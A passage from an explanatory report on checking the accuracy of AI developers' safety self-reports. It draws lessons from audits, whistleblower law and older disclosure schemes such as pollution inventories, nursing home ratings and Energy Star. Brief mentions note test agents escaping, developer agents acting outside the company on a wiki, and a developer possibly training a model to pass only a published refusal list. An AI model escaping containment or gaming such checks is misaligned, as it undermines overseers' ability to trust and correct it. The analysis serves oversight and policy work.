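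California may go further by placing third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026, with the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, as co-author. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An auditor inside the company could watch staff make a decision, instead of reconstructing it a year later from surviving records.

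Legislators will consider the bill in the session that starts on 4 January 2027, according to White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. The speaker's backing improves its chances, but legislators removed a milder audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 after opposition. A federal law could also override whatever California passes. California has meanwhile adopted what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026).

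### Should companies escape penalties for flaws that an audit reveals?

An audit gives a company written evidence of its own failures. If an auditor finds that a developer gave one model ten days of outside testing instead of the two weeks it promised, the developer can no longer say it didn't know. For that reason, its lawyers might have advised against letting the auditor see release records.

This advice changes if the law has a safe harbour for companies that report and correct their violations. In the example, the developer might have 30 days to tell the attorney general and finish the missing tests. Managers who ordered staff to falsify the dates would get no protection.

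*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes safe harbours, in law and in developers' own policies, to protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established good practice. A researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, even if the purpose is to report the weakness.

It is hard to design a safe harbour that avoids what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a "liability gap". If a company could escape lawsuits over any flaw its auditor found, victims of that flaw might have nobody to sue. A safe harbour that covers only the state's fine avoids this problem but, in California, gives a developer little reason to open its records. One that also covered private lawsuits would give developers a much stronger reason, but would limit victims' ability to sue.

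### What may employees report?

Employees know whether the developer did what it says, often without having to investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees from retaliation for two kinds of report. Any employee may tell a government agency or a responsible manager about a suspected breach of the law, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a broken promise in the safety framework. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Either report requires only reasonable cause to believe it is true.

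Large developers must also give those safety employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and quarterly updates to their boards. If a company punishes someone for a protected report, the state can fine it at most $10,000, but the employee can also sue for damages. The company then has to prove that it had other sufficient reasons for the punishment.

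Earlier drafts of the California law covered more people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most employees from the special protection for reporting dangers. Legislators would not say who had asked for the changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended a narrower rule, arguing that very broad protection would encourage unfair use against companies and put their trade secrets at risk. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the changes "concerning".

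LawAI reads the law as letting any employee report a false declaration before anyone gets hurt, which is the protection that matters most for accuracy. Winshell's article in the San Francisco Public Press overstates the damage when it describes employees as unprotected unless harm has already happened or they can predict a catastrophe. The loss of protection for contractors is more serious, because developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. Outside evaluators have no protection either. A tester who finds that a developer misdescribed the results can report it, but the developer can then stop hiring them.

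SB 53's rules do not list journalists or private auditors among the people an employee may safely tell. An engineer who reports a false claim to the attorney general is legally protected, but may not be if they mention it to METR during a review.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

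The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

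Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled. It may have had good grounds. An auditor's contract usually limits what the auditor may see, and an employee who ignores those limits could expose customers' data or details that would help a hacker. But auditors learn a great deal from employees who volunteer information, such as the name of a log that nobody thought to request.

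The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what was prohibited will also avoid saying things that are allowed. METR published its report on the attack in late August, before the dismissals became public, so the next auditor may find OpenAI's staff more careful about what they say. A law that requires audits could reduce this problem by protecting employees who answer the auditor's questions truthfully and specifying which secrets they may share.

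### How auditors and employees do on the four checks

| Check | What auditors can do | What employees can do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published the declaration? | See internal records of whether the law applies to a model | Report a missing declaration to the state | Good |
| Does it agree with the developer's other statements? | Compare it with confidential documents, as METR did with Anthropic's survey | Report a misleading statement to the state | Good |
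| Did the developer do what it says? | Read decision records and interview staff, from the second assurance level up | See it in their daily work, but risk their jobs by telling outsiders | Good with deep access, fair otherwise |
| Is the risk classification right? | Test models before release and without safeguards; examine the developer's reasoning | Reveal internal disagreements about the class | Fair |

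## How accurate have software companies' public self-reports been?

The AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have counted how often developers misreport under them, but older rules also require companies to describe their own software in public. New York City requires employers to publish bias tests of their hiring software, Apple and Google require app developers to state what data their apps collect, and the European Union requires online platforms to record why they remove users' posts. Checkers have found many errors or contradictions in all three kinds of disclosure. They could prove errors most easily when they could run the software themselves, and they made the least progress in New York, where each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

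### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools similar to the grading program in the earlier example. An employer may use one on applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

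The auditor compares how applicants of different sexes and races fare. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is four-fifths of the men's, so their *impact ratio* is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied, but it has also given evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under other discrimination laws.

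The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would have to publish an audit because its recruiters rely more on the scores. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets these conditions, and an outsider can't tell from a job advertisement whether it does.

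### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The first large search for these audits took place in October and November 2023. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

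It is tempting to conclude that about 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. But Wright and colleagues coined the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a violation from a lawful absence. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and the law treats them very differently:

| Why an outsider found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
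| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it judged wrongly |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but thinks publishing it is too risky | Yes |
| It sends the notice to applicants by post or email | No, but it must still post the audit |
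| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Perhaps, because the posting must be clear and conspicuous |

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York City. Some employers may publish more than they have to, since one posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered. Nobody knows how many employers should have posted audits, so it is impossible to calculate what share did.

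Employers have a financial reason not to post their audits. Fines for one violation every day for a year would total at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In the posted audits, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. People at audit firms told another team of researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The tools in the posted audits may still have been as fair as reported. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. It might have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

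### What the posted audits left out

A second team, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), spent hundreds of hours searching for audits posted up to November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* describes the 116 they found, in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That share is much higher than nine ratios in 386, but it counts audits rather than individual ratios. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted.

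The larger problem was missing information. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above the tool also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.53. If all were women and it advanced them all, the ratio is 1.2. The true ratio could therefore be well above or below the published 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28 per cent.

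Some audits did not test the tool on real applicants. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real cases, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the results contained no information about how the tool treats people. The city's guidance, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires only an explanation of where test data came from. Most of the defects that Gerchick and colleagues found were in audits that followed the rules.

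The auditors had the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat, because the employer or the tool's vendor hired them. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Even a competent audit may miss discrimination, since the law requires only a few statistics. Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

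### Two public bodies check the same companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. The city department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

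Direct comparisons like this between a regulator and another checker are rare. Some of the 17 potential violations might turn out to be lawful, but even if only half are real, the department missed most of the actual violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

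A difference in legal powers probably doesn't explain the gap, because both bodies reviewed the same audits. The department treated a technical job as a paperwork check, and did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which was available to help. Its commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

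The department also relied on outsiders to identify companies to check. It took the 32 companies from lists of employers with posted audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company it checked had therefore already published something, and neither count covers employers that published nothing. A regulator can resolve null compliance much more easily than a student can, because it can ask an employer that has posted nothing what software it uses. Wright and colleagues thought the law did not allow the department to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

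The department relied on complaints instead, and received few. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The small number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool assessed them, and those who do complain may not get through. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

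The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations in the Comptroller's report. It may since have become more active. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told clients to expect tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more money and staff, and to list the hiring tools they use. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's Local Law 144 but requires only notices to applicants and no bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

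### Privacy labels that anyone can test

App makers have much less choice about whether to report. Since December 2020 Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app in its store, and Google introduced a similar label in 2022. The label lists the kinds of data the app collects, such as location or contacts. A developer can't avoid the label by deciding that its app is the wrong type, though it could delay the label by not updating the app.

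Developers fill in Apple's privacy labels themselves, and they have a reason to leave things out. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), which compares the labels with apps' privacy policies, cites research showing that fewer people want an app if its label discloses sensitive data collection. Apple admits in small print that it has not verified the information.

In *I checked Apple's new privacy 'nutrition labels.' Many were false*, *Washington Post* columnist Fowler (2021) checked a couple of dozen apps using only a phone and some monitoring software, and found that more than a dozen had misleading or plainly inaccurate labels. One game, the Satisfying Slime Simulator, was labeled "Data not collected" but sent information to Facebook, Google and other companies, including a way to track the phone. These were spot checks, not a random sample, so they don't show how common false labels were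 across the store.

Some companies fixed errors because of the publicity. The makers of the game Match 3D and the social network Rumble changed their labels, and the children's broadcaster PBS changed how its video app communicates with Google. The Slime label was still wrong when the column appeared. According to CPO Magazine, Apple said it routinely audits labels and can reject an app's updates or remove the app from the store. Two senior members of Congress wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, urging the company to make the labels more reliable (*Misleading and Inaccurate iOS Privacy Labels*, 2021).

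The technology blogger John Gruber defended the labels at Daring Fireball (2021), arguing that Apple can't practically verify every label but that the threat of penalties and bad publicity still makes companies report more accurately. He cited as evidence the apps that had changed what they actually did with data. His argument is good for companies like PBS, which have a reputation to protect, but weaker for the makers of what he called "rather obscure apps".

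Google's labels did no better when Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, compared those of 40 of the most popular apps in Google's store with their privacy policies in 2023. Nearly 80 per cent of the apps had discrepancies, and 40 per cent had serious ones. Only six apps earned an "OK", according to MediaPost's *Mozilla Finds Contradictions Between Google Play Store Data Safety Labels, Privacy Policies*.

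Mozilla's result is less conclusive than Fowler's, despite the higher number. The mistake may be in the policy rather than the label, since lawyers may have written the policy broadly to cover data that the app might collect one day. Some of the discrepancies may also have been within Google's rules, which let developers leave out data they share with "service providers" (CDP Institute, *80% of Google Play Store Data Safety Labels Contain Errors*, 2023). A developer that used this exemption could follow the rules and still mislead its users.

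Academic researchers have automated Fowler's kind of test. *Lalaine* (2022) compares the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent and their apparent purposes for sending it. Another team used software to look for possible privacy violations in the code of more than a million Android apps. At that scale even an obscure developer has some chance of being caught, whereas Mozilla's sample of 40 covered about one in every 67,500 apps in Google's store.

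Testing works so well here because the software runs on the tester's own phone and the label makes a definite claim about something the tester can record. The developer can't choose which version the tester sees without treating some customers differently. But testers usually can't check what the developer does with data once it reaches the developer's servers. If a label says an app collects email addresses only to manage accounts, a tester can watch the address leave the phone but usually can't tell whether the company later uses it for advertising.

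### Europe's record of deleted posts

The EU's Digital Services Act lets outsiders compare hundreds of millions of platforms' self-reports but gives them little means of testing them. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must send a statement of reasons to the user and to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this "revolutionary" because earlier reports gave only totals for six months or more, with little information about individual decisions.

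The largest platforms must also publish reports with totals, so they describe the same decisions twice. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own reports. All eight met the law's requirements, but most left out important details that the form made optional. The researchers found so many inconsistencies that they questioned the data's reliability.

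According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. If the reports and the database used the same definition of "fully automated", one of them was wrong.

The platforms may have an innocent explanation. The 2023 analysis found that the database's form did not entirely suit what platforms needed to report, so they may have had to put their decisions in categories that didn't fit. A researcher would need the platforms' internal logs to find out. Publishing a few forbidden posts and timing their deletion would reveal very little about millions of decisions, although a deletion within a second is probably automated.

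The database also shows the limits of a common, machine-readable format like the one Illinois will require for its summaries of AI risk assessments. The format let a small team compare 353 million entries, which would have been impossible with separate web pages, but it did not ensure that companies used the same definitions or filled in the optional fields.

### Claims that a single test can disprove

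Outsiders can expose false claims about AI systems when they can observe the product, as Fowler could, but not when the company controls the evidence or decides whether the rules apply. The New York audits are a partial exception, because they contained enough numbers for Gerchick and colleagues to find serious faults without running a hiring tool. Checkers also need to know what to look for and have a reason to look carefully. The city department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17.

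Outsiders can test a released AI model much as they can test an app. The critic who asked Grok 4 for instructions for making a nerve agent did much the same as Fowler and needed only an account. But most AI models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can change a model after one critic tests it, and a second critic may be unable to repeat the result.

AI developers' claims are also harder to disprove than app developers' privacy claims. An app's claim of "Data not collected" is false if the app sends one user's data once. One seriously harmful answer might not disprove a claim that a model answers at most 1 per cent of harmful requests, and dozens might not disprove a claim that it presents a "low risk". A regulator could ask developers for more claims that a single counterexample would disprove, such as that a model refuses every request on a published list. The developer might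 then train the model to refuse those requests and little else, so testers would also need requests that the developer had not seen.

Claims about a developer's internal work, such as how many test agents escaped, are more like the entries in the European database. Outsiders can compare these claims with each other but can't see the logs they are based on.

Null compliance will be a problem for California's AI law too, because outsiders can't look up whether a company has trained a model above the law's threshold. The EU register avoids part of the problem because a provider that considers its hiring program "not high-risk" must publicly declare that. If New York had required the same, the 23 employers that told researchers the law didn't apply to them would have had to say so publicly, and their own recruiters could have contradicted them.

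## What did publication do to accuracy in other industries?

Four American disclosure schemes, covering factories, nursing homes, heart surgeons and household appliances, have run long enough for researchers to study separately whether behaviour improved and whether the reports became more accurate. Factories and surgeons probably improved. There is less evidence that the reports became more accurate, and when they did, publication alone was seldom the reason. The two questions need separate answers because a factory that reports half as much pollution as last year may have cleaned up, or it may have changed the way it estimates. The published figure alone doesn't show which, yet people often cite figures like this as proof that disclosure works.

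### Factories that estimate their own pollution

Since 1988 the United States has required plants in the main manufacturing industries to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Plants mostly estimate their releases, for example by multiplying the tonnes of metal they melt by a standard quantity of fumes per tonne. A plant that switches to a lower standard quantity reports less pollution even if its actual releases haven't changed.

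Reported releases fell by 37 per cent between 1988 and 1993. According to EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2015* (2017), reported air releases fell by 56 per cent between 2005 and 2015, mainly because power companies burned less coal and fitted pollution controls to their coal plants. At least some of this later fall was real, because a company can't easily fake burning less coal. But companies may have burned less because gas was cheaper rather than because their emissions were public.

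*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported emissions with chemical concentrations at EPA's monitoring stations. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. A mismatch at one station is weak evidence of inaccurate reporting, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other plants, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions elsewhere.

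Their other test looks only at the first digit of each number. In many collections of figures that range from tiny to huge, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. This regularity is called Benford's law, and the expected share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is

log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*).

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
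| Expected share (per cent) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

A quantity that grows at a steady rate spends much longer starting with a 1 than with a 9, because it has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11 per cent to get from 900 to 1,000. People who make numbers up tend not to reproduce this pattern.

Where the first digits of the monitors' readings showed the expected decline in frequency from 1 to 9, de Marchi and Hamilton thought the plants' reports should show it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which the researchers took as a sign that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

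The digit test can't distinguish a lie from a lazy guess, or identify the plant responsible. It would also miss the fraud if every plant reported exactly half its true emissions. The first digits would still follow Benford's law, because halving every figure is like changing the unit of measurement, and the law holds in any unit. The inventory's figures as a whole do fit the law, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

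Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to examine the lead emissions that plants reported before and after a major change in EPA's lead rules in 2001. They found that the figures became significantly more accurate after the change, and suggested that companies had invested in better reporting and that the public had become more aware of lead. Plants had already been reporting publicly for 13 years when the rules changed, so publication alone doesn't explain the timing.

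Public alarm seems to have had a similar effect on water suppliers, about 50,000 of which report their own lead levels to EPA. A supplier whose reading is above a federal threshold must take costly corrective steps. According to UMass Amherst, researchers found that about 3 per cent of medium-sized suppliers had reported readings rounded exactly to the threshold, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Such readings almost disappeared after 2016, the year of the state of emergency over lead in the water of Flint, Michigan, though some suppliers may have switched to a less visible form of manipulation, such as sampling cleaner taps.

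EPA took 35 years from the first public reports to obtain direct measurements near the plants. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* describes how EPA made 20 industrial facilities temporarily install air monitors. In 2023 the readings showed that the companies' estimates had been badly wrong. Twenty facilities are too few to establish how wrong the average plant's estimates are.

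### Nursing homes that helped to rate themselves

The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, gives every nursing home between one and five stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) examines these ratings for 2009 to 2013. Certified inspectors visited each home and set its starting score. The home then reported its own staffing and measures of the quality of care. Broadly, each of these two self-reported categories added a star to the home's score if it was rated five stars and removed one if it was rated one star. An average home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore raise itself to five.

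The extra stars were valuable. In California, three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day and five-star homes made $16.88, a difference of about $200,000 a year for an average-sized home of 87 residents. Good homes may also be more profitable for other reasons, but Han and colleagues cite separate research finding that five-star homes gained more than 6 per cent in market share after the ratings came out, while one-star homes lost 8 per cent.

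Over the five years, the share of homes reporting four or five stars for quality rose from about 40 to 60 per cent, while the distribution of inspection stars did not change. This difference is only weak evidence that homes inflated their reports, because the agency awards inspection stars on a curve within each state, so the average inspection rating can't rise much even if every home improves.

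Complaints to the state of California provided a better test. If homes had earned their extra stars, those whose self-reported scores raised them from three stars to five should have received fewer complaints than those that stayed at three. Han and colleagues examined records from 1,219 homes and found no significant difference. The same was generally true at other inspection scores, except among homes with four inspection stars, where one of the two comparisons showed a difference. High self-reported scores also did not predict a better inspection the following year.

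To estimate how many homes had inflated their ratings, the researchers selected 1,345 yearly records that looked honest because the home had gained no stars from its own reports and had received relatively few complaints. From these they predicted the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033 records, given the home's size, ownership and other features. The actual rating was higher than this in 184 cases, or 6 per cent of the suspect records. A looser statistical margin raised the number to 379, or 12.5 per cent. The journal version is *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018). HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings* gives that version's estimate as 6 to 8.5 per cent of homes.

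These percentages are rough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed inflation directly and could count complaints but not judge how serious each was. The "honest" group excluded homes that honestly earned an extra star, so the predictions may be too low for such homes, and the method may wrongly flag them. It would also miss homes that exaggerated only slightly.

Payroll records gave the agency a way to check staffing that did not depend on statistics. The agency announced the change as part of a series of reforms that began in late 2014, and in 2018 it started to base its staffing star ratings on payroll data. Kaiser Health News reported that year that most homes had fewer nurses and care staff than they had previously claimed. Not all of the gap came from false reports. Homes had earlier reported their staffing only for the two weeks before an inspection, when they had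 a strong reason to add shifts, so even accurate numbers could mislead families about staffing during the rest of the year.

### Surgeons who described their own patients

New York State began collecting the results of heart bypass operations in 1989, and published hospitals' death rates the next year. Surgeons who accept the sickest patients will lose more of them, so the state adjusted the figures for risk:

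adjusted death rate = (actual rate ÷ expected rate) × state average.

The expected death rate depends on how ill the patients were before surgery. Suppose a hospital's actual death rate, its expected rate and the state average are all 3 per cent. Its adjusted rate is then also 3 per cent. If the staff record more illnesses for the same patients and the expected rate rises to 4 per cent, the adjusted rate falls to 2.25 per cent, although just as many patients die.

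New York hospitals supplied the information about how ill their patients were. In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that hospitals recorded several risk factors, such as heart failure and chronic lung disease, much more often after the state began publishing results. They argued that this change in recording, rather than better surgery, explained part of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate.

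The increase in recorded illnesses could have come from hospitals padding their records. It could also have come from more complete records, as defenders of the report cards reasonably argued, because hospitals had little reason to write down every illness before 1989. The state compared the hospitals' entries with a sample of patients' charts, which could expose an invented illness. This check was less likely to expose a generous diagnosis, because the hospital's own doctors write the charts and have some discretion over what counts as chronic lung disease.

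Deaths are much harder to disguise. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, Duke University researchers used national Medicare data to confirm that outcomes for New York's patients had "improved markedly" since the program began, and found no evidence that patients had lost access to surgery. Bypass operations were becoming safer in other states too, so the report cards can't account for all of the improvement. But New York's surgery probably did improve, even if the official figures exaggerated how much.

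The figures affected surgeons more than hospitals. MDedge describes an analysis by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of data from 1989 to 2002. It found that neither good nor bad reports changed a hospital's market share, but that surgeons with low grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. Deciding whether a patient's cough counted as lung disease could therefore affect a surgeon's career.

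### Appliances that did not exist

The US government's Energy Star label identifies products that use less energy than ordinary ones. The EPA started the program in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Energy Department. The label is voluntary, but it helps manufacturers sell their products, because buyers of many labeled products qualify for tax credits or rebates and federal agencies must normally buy efficient models. For most products, manufacturers submitted their own energy figures.

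The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested this system from June 2009 to March 2010. Its investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 invented products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that officials approved 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. Two of the fake companies received orders or enquiries from real businesses that had found them on the Energy Star website.

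One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automatic system accepted its plausible energy figures, and probably nobody read the description. The website picture of an approved "room air cleaner" showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes.

The investigators learned most from the products that officials questioned. A fake dehumidifier was supposedly 20 per cent more efficient than any on the approved list. Officials asked the company whether the figure was right, and approved the product when it said yes by email. They also accepted an email assurance that an air cleaner met a safety standard. But they rejected a fan and a light bulb after checking with independent organizations instead of the applicant.

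Officials told GAO that the warning on application forms about criminal penalties for false statements had some deterrent value. The warning cited the wrong section of US law and was missing from some forms.

Computer monitors had carried the label for 18 years by then. EPA's inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked, and *Consumer Reports* had criticised the program in 2008. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), EPA itself tested no labeled products from 1992 to 2001 and only 244 models from 2002 to 2009, when more than 40,000 models qualified for the label.

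The covert test showed that a fraudulent manufacturer could easily get the label, but it did not measure how many had done so. GAO did not examine the checks on products already in shops. EPA responded that 98 per cent of the products tested in a 2009 review had complied, according to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*. The Energy Department's early results, from appliances it bought in stores, were worse. Microgrid Knowledge's *Energy Star failings* reports that 16 per cent of refrigerators, 18 per cent of clothes washers and 29 per cent of room air conditioners failed the first round. Some of these could have passed the retest, and the program had completed less than half of its tests.

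Since 1 January 2011, manufacturers have needed independent certification, based on tests in a recognised laboratory, to use the label. The two agencies had agreed on independent testing in September 2009, before GAO published its findings, so the covert test probably did more to speed up the reform than to cause it. The certification bodies also retest a share of the models already on sale. They choose at least half of these at random, and the manufacturer may not pick the unit they test.

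In 2023 these bodies tested 1,218 models and found 94 per cent compliant, according to Energy Star (2024). EPA disqualified 74 products. The drop from 98 per cent in 2009 doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because EPA selects up to half of the models itself and has tightened many of the standards. We also can't tell whether accuracy has risen, since nobody ran the same random test before and after 2011. The reform did stop companies from getting nonexistent appliances certified, as the investigators had done, because a laboratory needs a real appliance to test.

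Some conflicts of interest remain. Manufacturers pay for the retests, as Energy Star's *Verification Testing of Products* explains, and certification bodies retest products they approved themselves, so they may be reluctant to find their own mistakes. The program's management is also changing under a transition plan that EPA and the Energy Department finalized in September 2026 (Freedman 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*).

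### What made the reports more accurate?

| | Independent measurement | Value of a good figure to the reporter | Random checks | Did behaviour improve? | Did reports become truer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Air monitors, but not beside most plants | Mainly reputation | Hardly any | Probably, for several reasons | Yes for lead, after 2001 |
| Nursing homes | Inspections and complaints; later, payroll records | About $200,000 a year for two extra stars | Few | Little sign in complaints or inspections | Yes for staffing, once payroll records replaced self-reports |
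| Heart surgeons | Death records, but not for how ill patients were | A surgeon's career; little for hospitals | A sample of charts | Probably | Disputed |
| Energy Star | Laboratory tests | Sales, tax credits and rebates | Very few before 2011; regular since | Uncertain | Probably, but without a before-and-after test |

Independent measurement seems to matter most. Payroll records exposed overstated staffing, and air monitors exposed underestimated pollution. But someone also has to compare the measurements with what was reported, which can take years. EPA was already operating air monitors when factories began to report, but academics didn't publish a comparison of the monitor readings with the factories' reports until 2006, 18 years later. Critics of New York's report cards took about five years, and the first systematic study of inflated nursing home ratings appeared about seven years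 after the start of the period it covered.

How much an organisation gains from a good published figure affects the kind of error it makes. Nursing homes that stood to gain most from extra stars were the most likely to gain them through self-reported data, as the earlier model of misreporting would predict. Factories gained much less from reporting low emissions, but their estimates were still poor. Careful measurement costs money, and a company that gains nothing from accuracy may not pay for it. Reducing the reward for a favourable declaration would therefore discourage fraud but not carelessness.

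Without random checks, no one can say how common misreporting is. None of the four schemes had a large random check from the start, so there is very little before-and-after evidence. The Gujarat experiment is stronger partly because its researchers took measurements at a random sample of plants under both systems.

The four cases can't show exactly how much each feature contributed, because they differ in many other ways. They may also be worse than typical, since schemes with honest reports attract less attention.

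### How far do AI developers resemble them?

AI developers, like the factories, choose their own estimation methods, and can report less risk just by changing the test. But anyone can in principle monitor factory fumes once they drift into public air. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model leaves nothing for outsiders to measure unless the model acts outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

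Digit tests won't help much with AI either, because they need thousands of comparable figures and a model report contains few. A simpler check might help if developers published numerical thresholds instead of vague frameworks. Readers could then look for scores that bunch just below a threshold, as the water suppliers' lead readings did.

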